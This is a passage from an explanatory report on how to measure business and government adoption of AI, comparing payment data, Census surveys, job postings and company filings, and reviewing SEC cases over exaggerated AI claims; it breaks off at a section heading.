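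Renamed jobs are harder to detect. In early 2022, Indeed Hiring Lab counted 264 US job titles for which at least five postings put AI in the title. In early 2026 it counted 822, and 63 percent of them were outside technology occupations. Some are surely new jobs, and others may be old jobs with a new label. An analyst can try to tell which by comparing the duties with those in the employer's earlier ads for the same team.

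The most serious problem is that an organization may need no new staff to use a chat assistant. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which links ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to workers' roles, found active use across job functions and levels of seniority. Use of the product grew rapidly up to March 2026. Yet Lightcast found that mentions of ChatGPT in job postings fell between 2024 and 2025, which it attributes to a shift from chatbots toward AI agents. Employers may also have stopped listing a skill that they now take for granted, just as few ads ask for experience with search engines. Mentions of agents could also fall, since a department that buys a ready-made agent may need only an administrator it already employs.

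Indeed Hiring Lab found that about 6 percent of US firms that were hiring had posted an AI-related job by late 2025. The other 94 percent may well include firms whose staff use ChatGPT heavily. A lack of AI postings is decent evidence that a company isn't building its own AI, but it is almost no help in judging whether its staff use AI.

Plans to adopt AI may not show up in postings either, at least at first. In an experiment with German employers, *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) found that information about automation raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, from 71 percent. Over the next four months, their job advertising didn't measurably change. Four months is short, so this doesn't show that the plans were empty.

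### Hiring cuts that employers blame on AI

Some employers now say they are hiring fewer people because AI does part of the work. If true, that would be good evidence of regular use. But blaming AI sounds better than admitting to weak sales, and some companies have exaggerated how much they automate.

Hosseini and Lichtinger have some of the best evidence that the effect is real. In the six quarters after the start of 2023, junior employment at firms that had advertised for integrators fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. Junior employment fell mainly because the adopters slowed hiring, not because people left. Senior employment showed no such break. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in the adopters' junior job ads.

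But the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. In that case, the cuts are evidence of what managers believed about AI, but only weak evidence that their firms were using it. A firm might also have moved money from junior posts to AI projects before those projects did any of the juniors' work.

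Other data are mixed. A payroll study cited by Lodefalk (2026) found a 16 percent fall in employment among young US workers in occupations exposed to AI, but exposure describes what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer uses it. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* (2026) found no reduction in total postings at firms or in industries with more AI adoption. Both findings can be right if firms hire fewer junior workers and more of other kinds, a possibility the San Francisco Fed allows for. US job openings reached 7.7 million in October 2026, the most since May 2024, according to Inside INdiana Business' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024* (2026), but a national total is too broad to show whether hiring has shifted in this way.

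An employer's claim that AI explains its hiring cuts is more believable if:

- the cuts are in work that its AI tools can do, and began after staff started using them
- similar employers without the tools didn't cut as much
- it still handles the same volume of work, such as calls answered or claims processed
- it hasn't moved the work to contractors or an overseas office

The volume of work is probably the most useful thing to check, because it would also fall if the company were simply shrinking. If the employer advertises the same posts again a year later, the automation probably didn't work as well as the employer said.

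### Government targets and filled posts

Governments often announce how many AI specialists they intend to hire, so researchers can compare the target with the number hired. In 2024 the Biden administration expected federal agencies to make about 500 hires for AI and "AI-enabling" jobs by September 2025. By October 2024 it had counted more than 250, which was roughly on schedule because the two-year effort was about half over.

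The count is a weak measure of how much AI expertise the government gained. "AI-enabling" is a loose category that can include data and software staff who rarely work on AI. The count also leaves out departures. The Trump administration revoked the order behind the hiring drive in January 2025 and soon afterward dismissed many recently hired federal employees, so an analyst would need to know how many of those counted are still in their posts.

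Federal job ads can't be used to count AI hires, because one announcement can cover several vacancies or close without a hire. Personnel data is better but doesn't clearly identify who works on AI. The government has had an occupational category for data scientists since 2021, but AI staff may also be classified under computer science or IT management.

GAO reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon had not defined or identified its AI workforce. The department had begun to describe the relevant job roles, but had not made anyone responsible for finishing the work or set a timeline. Without a definition, it couldn't reliably say how many AI staff it had or how many more it needed. If it reported that the number had doubled, the increase might only reflect counting more job titles.

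Even a perfect count of AI specialists would cover only part of the Pentagon's adoption. Contractors build and run many of its systems, and their staff don't appear in its personnel records. The count would also miss most users of GenAI.mil, because using a chatbot to write a report doesn't change their job titles.

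## Measuring company adoption from payments and surveys

In March 2026, 50.4 percent of US businesses paid for AI, according to the *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) from Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and bill-payment software. The Census Bureau's survey for early March found that only 18.9 percent of businesses used AI. People quote both figures as the adoption rate for American business. Much of the gap probably comes from Ramp's unusual customers, and some from how firms answer the Census questionnaire.

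### How each figure is built

Ramp's index counts a business as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product or service (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). A company with thousands of employees therefore counts even if it buys only a single $20 subscription. The payments come from customers' Ramp cards and from the bills they pay through its software. Ramp's models extract the individual items from the receipts and invoices that customers upload. The spring figure drew on more than 50,000 businesses, and by the autumn the index covered more than 85,000.

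In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI at all in the past two weeks. The sample is 1.2 million businesses with employees, split into six groups of 200,000. The bureau surveys a different group every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks.

According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), about 20,000 businesses answered each survey in late 2025, around one in ten of those that received it. The respondents are close to the national mix of firm sizes, but they may differ from other businesses in other ways. If the businesses that didn't respond use AI more or less than those that did, the estimated adoption rate will be wrong, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

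### Ramp's customers

Ramp says its customers are more "tech-forward" than typical US businesses, so its index describes those customers, not the whole country. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) announces that the bank now republishes the index in data series whose titles refer to "Ramp Businesses". But the post describes the result, more than half, as a share of "all businesses".

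Having too many technology companies can't be the only reason Ramp's rates are higher than the Census rates, because the gap also appears within industries. In March, 68 percent of Ramp's finance customers and 44 percent of its retailers paid for AI. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, the early May rates were 33.9 percent for finance and about 14 percent for retail. Even Ramp's lowest sector, accommodation and food services, was at 28 percent, well above the Census rate for the whole economy. Firm size doesn't explain the gap either, because only 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees told the bureau that they used AI.

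Venture backing may also explain some of the gap between Ramp's adoption rate and the Census rate, but probably not all of it. In March, 80 percent of Ramp's venture-backed customers paid for AI, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026). If a fifth of Ramp's customers had venture backing, the rate among the others would still be 43 percent. More than half would need venture backing for the others to match the Census rate. Even a restaurant or builder without outside investors may be unusual, though, if it has moved its finances to a new software platform.

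Payment data from an ordinary bank provide a better test. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) looks for payments for more than 500 AI tools by 4.6 million small firms that banked with Chase between 2019 and 2025. In 2025, 12 percent of the firms paid for generative AI, up from 6.3 percent in 2024 and 3.8 percent in 2023. Ramp's rate for December 2025 alone was 46.6 percent, nearly four times as high.

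The comparison is imperfect because JPMorganChase includes firms with no employees, which are less likely to pay for AI, and presumably misses subscriptions charged to another bank's card. The 12 percent also excludes other kinds of AI, although the next most common kind, for marketing, reached only 2.7 percent of firms. But JPMorganChase counts any firm that paid during the year, which should make its rate higher than a monthly one. Counting payments evidently doesn't produce a high adoption rate by itself, so Ramp's customer base is the most likely explanation for most of the difference.

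### What payments and respondents miss

Neither set of payment data includes free tools or AI features inside other software. Ramp thinks its data especially undercounts Google's Gemini, because many companies get it at no extra charge with Google's office software. Adding free use would raise Ramp's rate and widen the gap with the Census figure, while removing unused subscriptions would lower Ramp's rate.

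The Census rate depends on what one person at each business knows. In late 2025, 10 to 11 percent of respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. If all of those businesses had been using it, the rate would have been about 28 percent instead of 18, still far below Ramp's.

Respondents who wrongly answer "no" are harder to count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, uses a longer questionnaire that the bureau sent out between November 2025 and early 2026. It found that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, but that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms. Some respondents must have known that their staff used AI and still not counted it as use by the business. If one employee tidies up emails with a chatbot, the owner may reasonably not think of the business as an AI user, but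 Ramp would count it as an adopter if the firm paid for the chatbot.

### The Census question and its three wordings

From September 2023, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services". On November 17, 2025, it began asking about AI in "any of its business functions". The national rate was 10 percent in September under the old wording and 17.3 percent in November under the new one, according to the think tank EIG. The broader wording probably explains much of the increase, since there is no other evidence that AI use rose by nearly three-quarters in two months.

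The Census Bureau had learned from interviews that the old wording of its question confused people, according to an explanation quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Some respondents thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered "no" and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

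The change affected some industries much more than others. By Allen's figures, the rate rose by 159 percent among manufacturers, to about 12 percent of firms, and by 47 percent in professional services, which include law and consulting, to about 33 percent. Perhaps manufacturers had taken "producing goods" to mean only the factory floor and left out AI use in the office.

The bureau had used the old wording to measure substantial use and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The new series better measures how many businesses use AI at all, but it probably includes more light use. The change also broke the series. A Census economist who spoke to Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had opposed the new wording because the bureau would lose its record of growth since 2023.

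In a September 2025 chart, the investment firm Apollo Global Management used the Census data to suggest that AI use was falling at large companies, from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent in August. The Census Bureau reworded its question before anyone could tell whether the decline would last. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart a year later. Under the new wording, the rate for firms with at least 250 employees was around 30 percent in February 2026 and 40.7 percent in October. Joining the two series would show a fall followed by a large jump, but the new question would account for most of the jump.

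#### The European comparison

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) estimates how high the rate would have been if the old question had covered all business uses. It draws on a European survey that measures both AI use in production and AI use for any purpose. About 4 percent of firms in the European Union use AI in production. Across European countries, the share using it for any purpose is five times as high on average, because firms use AI more in marketing, administration and accounting.

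In November 2025, the Census Bureau found that 17 percent of US firms used AI in any business function, half the rate projected from European data. About 7 percent of US firms used AI in production in early 2025, so about 34 percent would have been using it for some purpose if the US followed the European pattern. The shortfall is larger if the projection starts from the October 2025 production rate of 10 percent, which gives 45.4 percent.

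The wording of the surveys is a more likely reason for the shortfall than the size of the firms they cover. The European survey asks about each of eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. A shop owner who doesn't think of automatic transcription as AI might answer "yes" to the European question and "no" to the American one. The bureau's two longer questionnaires, which list more technologies or functions, did find higher rates. The European survey also excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, but the St. Louis Fed found that leaving them out of the American data makes little difference.

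The projection may also be too high. It assumes that US firms understood "producing goods or services" as narrowly as European firms did. A consultant who used AI to write a client's marketing plan could reasonably have answered "yes" to the old Census question. If many did, the 7 percent already included uses that the projection adds again. The 45.4 percent estimate is especially doubtful because few European countries have production rates near 10 percent, and only Austria and Sweden were above the US rate of 7 percent. The 34 percent figure suggests that the Census rate is low, but it is too rough to replace it.

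#### "Super Intelligence"

The bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026. The month before, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this was formerly AI. Its examples also changed from mostly technologies, such as machine learning, to mostly tasks, such as marketing, coding and customer service.

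So far the rate has hardly moved. It was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A dip of 0.4 points is not unusual, since the rate fell by 1.4 points in early February between surveys with identical wording.

A steady total could hide two opposite effects. Some respondents may not recognize the new name, while others may recognize their own use in the new examples. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of businesses were unsure after the change, about three points more than in late 2025. The increase hints at confusion, but nobody has established that the new name is the reason. Even if every unsure business used AI, the total would be about 39 percent.

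### Firms, workers and executives

The Census rate gives a bakery with two employees the same weight as a national supermarket chain. Suppose a town has nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate is 10 percent, but 91 percent of employees work at a firm that uses AI. The share of employees who use AI themselves could be anything up to 91 percent.

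Weighting by employment matters in the US because employment is concentrated in large firms, which use AI more. According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but have 56 percent of employees. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the adoption rate rose from 18 to 32 percent.

Executives report much higher adoption in the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty. In November 2025, 78 percent of senior leaders, weighted by employment, said their firms used AI, and 54 percent said their firms used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Allen thinks such surveys differ mainly because of the mix of firms and the unit of measurement. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises adoption only from 18 to 32 percent, so something else must account for most of the 60-point gap between the two surveys.

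Executives may report more AI use partly because they know more about it. Allen notes that senior leaders may be best placed to describe their firms' use of AI, but may also feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. They may also count a small trial that a Census respondent would ignore. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The consulting firm McKinsey found an even higher figure in 2026, with almost nine in ten respondents reporting regular use somewhere in their organization. However, according to Benaich, more than a third of the respondents worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

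Reported use is higher in surveys of workers. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of individuals, about 41 percent of the labor force used generative AI at work in November 2025. The St. Louis Fed argues that the old gap between worker and firm surveys was mostly an artifact of the narrow Census question. Rewording the question reduced the gap but did not close it. Worker use should be no higher than 32 percent, the share of employees whose firms report using AI, but it is about 41 percent in the worker survey.

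Bonney and colleagues found that firms where workers use AI for their tasks account for 41 percent of employment. The worker survey found the same percentage, but the firm figure counts everyone at those firms, whether or not they use AI. The two figures are hard to reconcile because both can be right only if nearly every employee of those firms uses AI. The surveys don't cover exactly the same people or period, but that is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Managers who answer for a whole firm probably miss much of their staff's AI use, although some workers may exaggerate theirs.

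### The figures side by side

| Measure | Latest figure | Share of what | Main reasons it differs from the current Census rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, any business function | 25.0% (two weeks to November 1, 2026) | Firms with employees | This is the current Census rate |
| Census survey, production only | 10% (September 2025) | Firms with employees | Older, and left out much office work |
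| Census survey, weighted by employment | 32% (winter 2025–26) | Employees, by employer | Large firms use AI more |
| Projection from European data | 34% (early 2025) | Firms with employees | Assumes the European pattern and a more detailed question |
| Ramp | 56.8% (October 2026) | Ramp's customers | Unusual customers, and one payment is enough |
| JPMorganChase, generative AI | 12% (2025) | Small firms, some without employees | Older, and leaves out free tools and larger firms |
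| Worker survey, any use | 41% (November 2025) | Workers | Includes use that employers don't report |
| Worker survey, daily use | 12% (November 2025) | Workers | Counts only daily users |
| Executive survey | 78% (November 2025) | Employees, by employer | Weighted by employment, and senior leaders answer |

The Census rate is the best starting point for estimating the share of American businesses that use AI, though it is more likely to be too low than too high. The worker survey is better for studying office workers. Ramp's index is the best of these sources for studying the companies most likely to buy AI early and for comparing vendors. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI.

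The Ramp and Census figures are closer on growth in adoption than on its level. Between March and October, Ramp's rate rose by 6.4 percentage points and the Census rate by about 6. Either series may be enough for an analyst who only wants to know whether adoption is speeding up.

Comparisons of adoption rates across months should use the same edition of the data. Ramp changed its methods and enlarged its sample in the summer. TechInformed gives Ramp's adoption rate for July as 56 percent, but Kharazian's monthly changes imply about 55 percent for August. Ramp described adoption as still growing in August, so it has probably revised its July figure downward. An analyst who combined the two publications would find a decline that apparently isn't in Ramp's own series.

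### From whether firms use AI to how much

As more companies start paying for AI, the adoption rate becomes less informative, because it counts a trial subscription the same as a company-wide rollout. Ramp therefore began publishing spending per employee in the summer of 2026. In July the median adopter spent $12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1 percent was $7,401. By October the median adopter spent $16.32, firms in the top 10 percent spent $801, and those in the top 1 percent spent about $10,200. In both months the top 1 percent spent roughly 600 times as much per employee as the median adopter.

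The figure for the top 1 percent is unstable because it covers at most a few hundred companies. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian raised the July figure to almost $8,000 after late transactions came in, then reported a fall to $7,205 in August. The fall may reflect engineers' summer vacations as much as any loss of interest in AI. A one-month change in this figure is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

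Measuring spending per employee can also reverse the ranking based on adoption rates. Larger companies are more likely to pay for AI, but those with at least 100 employees spent a median of only $3 per employee in July, compared with $23 at companies with fewer than 25. Part of the gap arises because small companies divide each subscription among fewer people. A single $20 subscription comes to $10 per employee at a two-person firm and two cents at a firm of a thousand. But $3 per employee is still low for a large company, enough to buy $20 subscriptions for only 15 percent of the staff.

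Spending also varies by type of owner. Among companies that pay for AI, those with venture backing spent $76 per employee and those owned by private equity spent $7. An investor who expects an ordinary company to spend like a venture-backed one would greatly overestimate its AI use. Ramp's top spenders are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses supply about 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses.

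In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service and support accounted for 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June. The rise is one of the better signs in Ramp's data that AI is spreading beyond engineering, although it covers only a few months.

Small firms that bank with JPMorganChase spend even less. Those that first paid for AI in 2024 started at about $20 a month for the whole business, compared with about $50 for those that started in 2019 or 2021. Nearly three-quarters of the firms that paid for AI in 2025 used only one paid service. But firms were paying more regularly, with about 1.7 consistent payers for every sporadic one in 2025, up from about 1.2 in 2023. A firm that pays every month is more likely to be using the tool than one that paid once, although automatic renewals make this less certain.

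Surveys also show that much of the use is light. In November 2025, 12 percent of the labor force used generative AI at work every day, less than a third of those who used it at all. The share using it daily had grown by about a third in a year, so it is probably higher now. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

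Spending measures AI use only indirectly because prices change. AI companies charge many business customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Ramp found that the average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 around the end of the summer, and Kharazian reported a further 21 percent fall over a month in the autumn. A company spending $10,000 a month could buy about 8.7 billion tokens at the March price and 14.7 billion at $0.68, so its use could have grown by more than two-thirds without any increase in spending. Part of the fall in the average price may reflect a switch to cheaper models.

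Several technology companies rank their staff by token use, which encourages employees to inflate their usage, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing". In those companies, a rise in token use may not mean that AI is doing more useful work.

The timing of token use can indicate how much AI runs without supervision. If all use came from unsupervised programs that ran equally every day, Sunday would have about 14 percent of the week's use. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card purchases. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The pattern supports that conclusion for Ramp's customers, but it doesn't show that unsupervised use is shrinking.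 Sunday's share would also fall if unsupervised use grew but weekday use by staff grew faster.

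## Testing one company's claims

To check one company's claim about AI, an analyst works out which costs, contracts, staff changes or customers would exist if the claim were true, then looks for them. Payment data and surveys can't settle such a claim because they describe thousands of companies together. Most claims worth checking are about heavy use, for example that AI does nearly all of a particular job.

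### From the claim to the record

The analyst starts by writing down the company's exact words and the date. "AI handles 95 percent of orders" could mean that nobody touches those orders, or only that nobody in the restaurant does. It also matters whether the system is running or planned, and at how many sites. The next step is to list the records that should exist:

| Claim | Records to expect if it is true | Innocent reason they may be missing |
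|---|---|---|
| AI answers most of our customers' calls | A smaller call-center bill, payments for AI or computing | The number of calls rose |
| We built the AI ourselves | Engineers with the right skills, no license from another supplier | The company bought the firm that built it |
| More than 1,000 companies use our AI | Customers who confirm it, invoices that turn into cash | Customers asked for confidentiality |
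| AI let us cut 500 jobs | Fewer staff for the same volume of work, no extra contractors | The company hired for other work at the same time |

It also helps to ask what records would exist if the claim were false. A company that secretly uses people to do work it credits to AI has to recruit, pay and manage them, often through a contractor abroad. Job ads and worker profiles in the contractor's country may reveal these workers.

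### Filings and press releases

A company's claims carry the most legal risk in documents used to sell its shares. If the registration statement for a US share offering contains a false claim that matters to investors, buyers can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A public company's top executives must also certify its annual and quarterly reports. Claims in an interview about a product carry much less risk, and US law protects many of a public company's forecasts if they come with adequate warnings.

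But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has brought cases over AI claims in press releases, websites, social media posts and private pitch decks. A company that raises money with a misleading statement can break the law through negligence alone, according to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the SEC's order against a restaurant-technology company.

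Filings can also be false. The advertising company Kubient claimed in the documents for its public offering that its AI fraud detector had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data. The SEC alleged that the detector had analyzed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of such cases.

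The difference in risk is most useful when the two kinds of document disagree. If a press release claims that AI runs a company's warehouses but the annual report mentions only a pilot, the pilot is the better guess. Audited accounts are stronger evidence still, but only for what they cover. An auditor's opinion supports the figure for computing costs, but not a claim elsewhere in the annual report that AI handles 95 percent of orders.

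### How regulators caught false claims

#### Delphia and Global Predictions

Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, claimed that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking companies "about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that it had no such capability. In July 2021 Delphia admitted to SEC examiners that it had not used any client data and had no algorithm for doing so, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). Yet a version of the claim stayed on Delphia's website until August 2023, so a claim that has been public for years has not necessarily passed a check.

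Global Predictions, an adviser in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found both claims false but didn't say in its announcement which record disproved them. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

#### Presto Automation

Presto sold a system that takes spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the system eliminated human order taking. The SEC found that in the original version of Presto's own technology, workers in countries such as the Philippines and India entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, workers still entered about 70 percent of orders.

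Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent. Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed in by a worker in Manila counted as automated. It later disclosed that, even by that definition, its own technology averaged 85 percent. Until September 2022, every unit it had in commercial use ran on another company's AI, which Presto described as "our technology".

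The SEC's evidence included messages between executives, one of whom objected in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors although the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings between October and December 2023, after learning of the investigation. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, after taking Presto's finances into account.

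An outsider could have found some of the problems earlier. In December 2022 an asset manager who had read Presto's investor materials and met its executives told the company it should be open about having no patented technology and only one commercial deployment, which brought in very little of its revenue. These facts did not reveal the workers abroad, but they were enough to doubt that Presto was a leading AI company.

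#### Nate

Nate's shopping app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any retail website. In February 2020 an investor asked its founder, Albert Saniger, how often a human had to step in. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, according to a complaint by the SEC (2025). The complaint alleges that contract workers were completing virtually all orders by hand, and that in June 2021 an employee told Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". By then Nate had raised about $42 million.

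Investors tested the app, but the SEC alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to complete the purchases, and that Saniger gave them a list of investors' email addresses so that staff could process the investors' orders promptly. A better test would have been to place many orders at odd hours from accounts that Nate could not connect to an investor.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Nate used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center. Any investor with access to Nate's accounts should have been able to find the contractors' pay easily. Saniger, Nate's CEO, allegedly restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate, calling the data a trade secret. Investors could reasonably have treated a refusal to share that number as a reason not to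 invest.

A June 2022 article in The Information, a technology news site, raised doubts about Nate's AI. The company then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. Saniger has pleaded not guilty to criminal charges. As of June 2026, Quinn Emanuel considered this the first case over AI disclosures to head for trial rather than a settlement, so courts have not yet ruled on how far liability for such claims extends.

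#### iLearningEngines

The largest case of 2026 is against the former chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, which sold AI software for training and business automation. Prosecutors unsealed the indictment in April. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), the company reported in a 2024 SEC filing that it had $421 million in revenue the previous year, more than 1,000 business customers and about 4.4 million licensed users. Prosecutors allege that the executives invented customers and that at least 90 percent of the revenue was fake, which would leave no more than about $42 million that was real.

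The reported figures looked plausible, since about $96 a year per user and at most $421,000 per customer are not unusual prices for business software. The company also allegedly sent investors' and lenders' money to sham customers, who sent it back as payment, so that cash movements matched the figures. The way to catch this was to check the customers, many of which were shell companies controlled by employees, friends or relatives.

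Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that bet on share prices falling, challenged the company's revenue in August 2024, and the shares fell 54 percent, according to the trade site CFO Dive. Reports from such firms need checking too because the firms profit when shares fall, but that profit also pays for research that few others would do.

#### How much the law deters

These cases include only companies that got caught, so they can't show how common false AI claims are. The risk of getting caught may also be low, so the lack of a penalty doesn't show that a claim is true. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2026, 113 of which followed from earlier convictions or court orders. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes the total as part of a continued decline, but adds that the agency's leaders want staff to do more.

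### When AI is said to have replaced staff

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said in a press release that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

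Klarna's headcount is a poor test of either statement. It fell 38 percent, from 5,527 employees at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to the company's prospectus for a US share listing. But that period begins more than a year before the assistant launched. Klarna also got most of its customer-service agents from outsourcing companies, so replacing 700 of them would barely have changed its own headcount.

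The change of course is just as hard to see. By the autumn of 2025 Klarna had only about 2,900 employees, so it was still shrinking. Siemiatkowski had described hiring the new agents on flexible terms, much like Uber drivers, so they might not appear in the headcount either. Klarna seems to have added some people to a service that still relied heavily on AI, which is a smaller reversal than many headlines implied. What Klarna spends per customer service inquiry, including outsourced work, would be a better test than its headcount.

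### What the seller's accounts can show

A vendor's revenue limits how much its customers can have spent on its products. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to results it added in November to the filing for its planned share offering (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). If Anthropic's direct customers claimed to have paid it a total of $20 billion for use in that quarter, some of them would have to be wrong. The limit is slightly uncertain because the quarterly figure is unaudited (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026), and it may not apply to customers who buy through a reseller that adds its own markup.

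The filing also sets an upper limit on revenue from any single customer. According to the research firm Sacra, no customer provided more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra's figures imply revenue of about $35 billion for the twelve months to September, so no customer can have provided more than about $3.5 billion in those nine months.

More than 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 each over the twelve months. They averaged about $2.2 million each and accounted for 74 percent of revenue, while the other 40 million or so customers averaged around $230. Spending is clearly concentrated, but some large customers may build Claude into products they sell to others, in which case their spending doesn't measure how much their own staff used the model.

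The filing's most widely reported number, $895.4 billion, is not revenue at all. It is what Anthropic has agreed to pay for future purchases and leases, mainly of computing capacity:

| Item | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | Sales to customers |
| Short-term computing in the third quarter | $5 billion | A cost of operating now |
| Commitments without such conditions | $681.6 billion | Future payments to suppliers |
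| Commitments with conditions or termination rights | $213.8 billion | Payments that Anthropic may never make |
| Further estimated computing payments | $150–175 billion | Expected payments outside the $895.4 billion |

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that about 24 percent of the total is conditional and that some payments extend to 2045. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the whole $895.4 billion. The commitments are strong evidence that its managers expect demand to grow, because being wrong would be very expensive, but they are not evidence that customers have bought anything. The same money may also appear in a cloud company's order backlog, so adding the two would count it twice.

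The short-term computing bill reflects current activity more directly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links it to the shift from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third. A company might rent expensive capacity at short notice to serve more customer use than it planned for or to train new models, so the bill alone doesn't establish how much customers used.

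Revenue can also overstate independent demand. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. This can be legal, unlike the sham sales alleged at iLearningEngines, but the customer might not have bought as much with its own money. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reports that investors worry such deals have fueled an AI bubble. An analyst can check whether a vendor has funded its biggest customers.

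### Whether AI talk predicts anything

Li found that AI staffing did not rise after companies talked more about AI on earnings calls, so the amount of talk deserves almost no weight in forecasting a single company's AI hiring. It might still predict spending on outside tools, which Li did not measure. Calls are more useful as a source of claims to check. A claim like "our Ohio warehouse has used the system since March" can be checked because it names a place and a date, unlike "AI is transforming our business."

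Annual reports are also hard to compare because companies define AI differently. In December 2025 an SEC advisory committee recommended that companies state their definition and separately report AI's effects on their internal operations when these matter to investors. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that this recommendation is not a rule. SEC staff said in 2024 that they would look for a reasonable basis behind claims about AI's prospects, but that statement is not a rule either. Until companies use a common definition, counts of how often they mention AI will partly reflect their choice of words.

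## How many prototypes reach regular use

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were all for prototypes. An analyst who finds such an award will want to know how often similar ones led to regular use. The best-documented record is that of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon set up in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military. Its success rate ranges from 14 to 56 percent depending on how one counts, with success defined as a follow-on contract rather than daily use.

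### Why working prototypes stall

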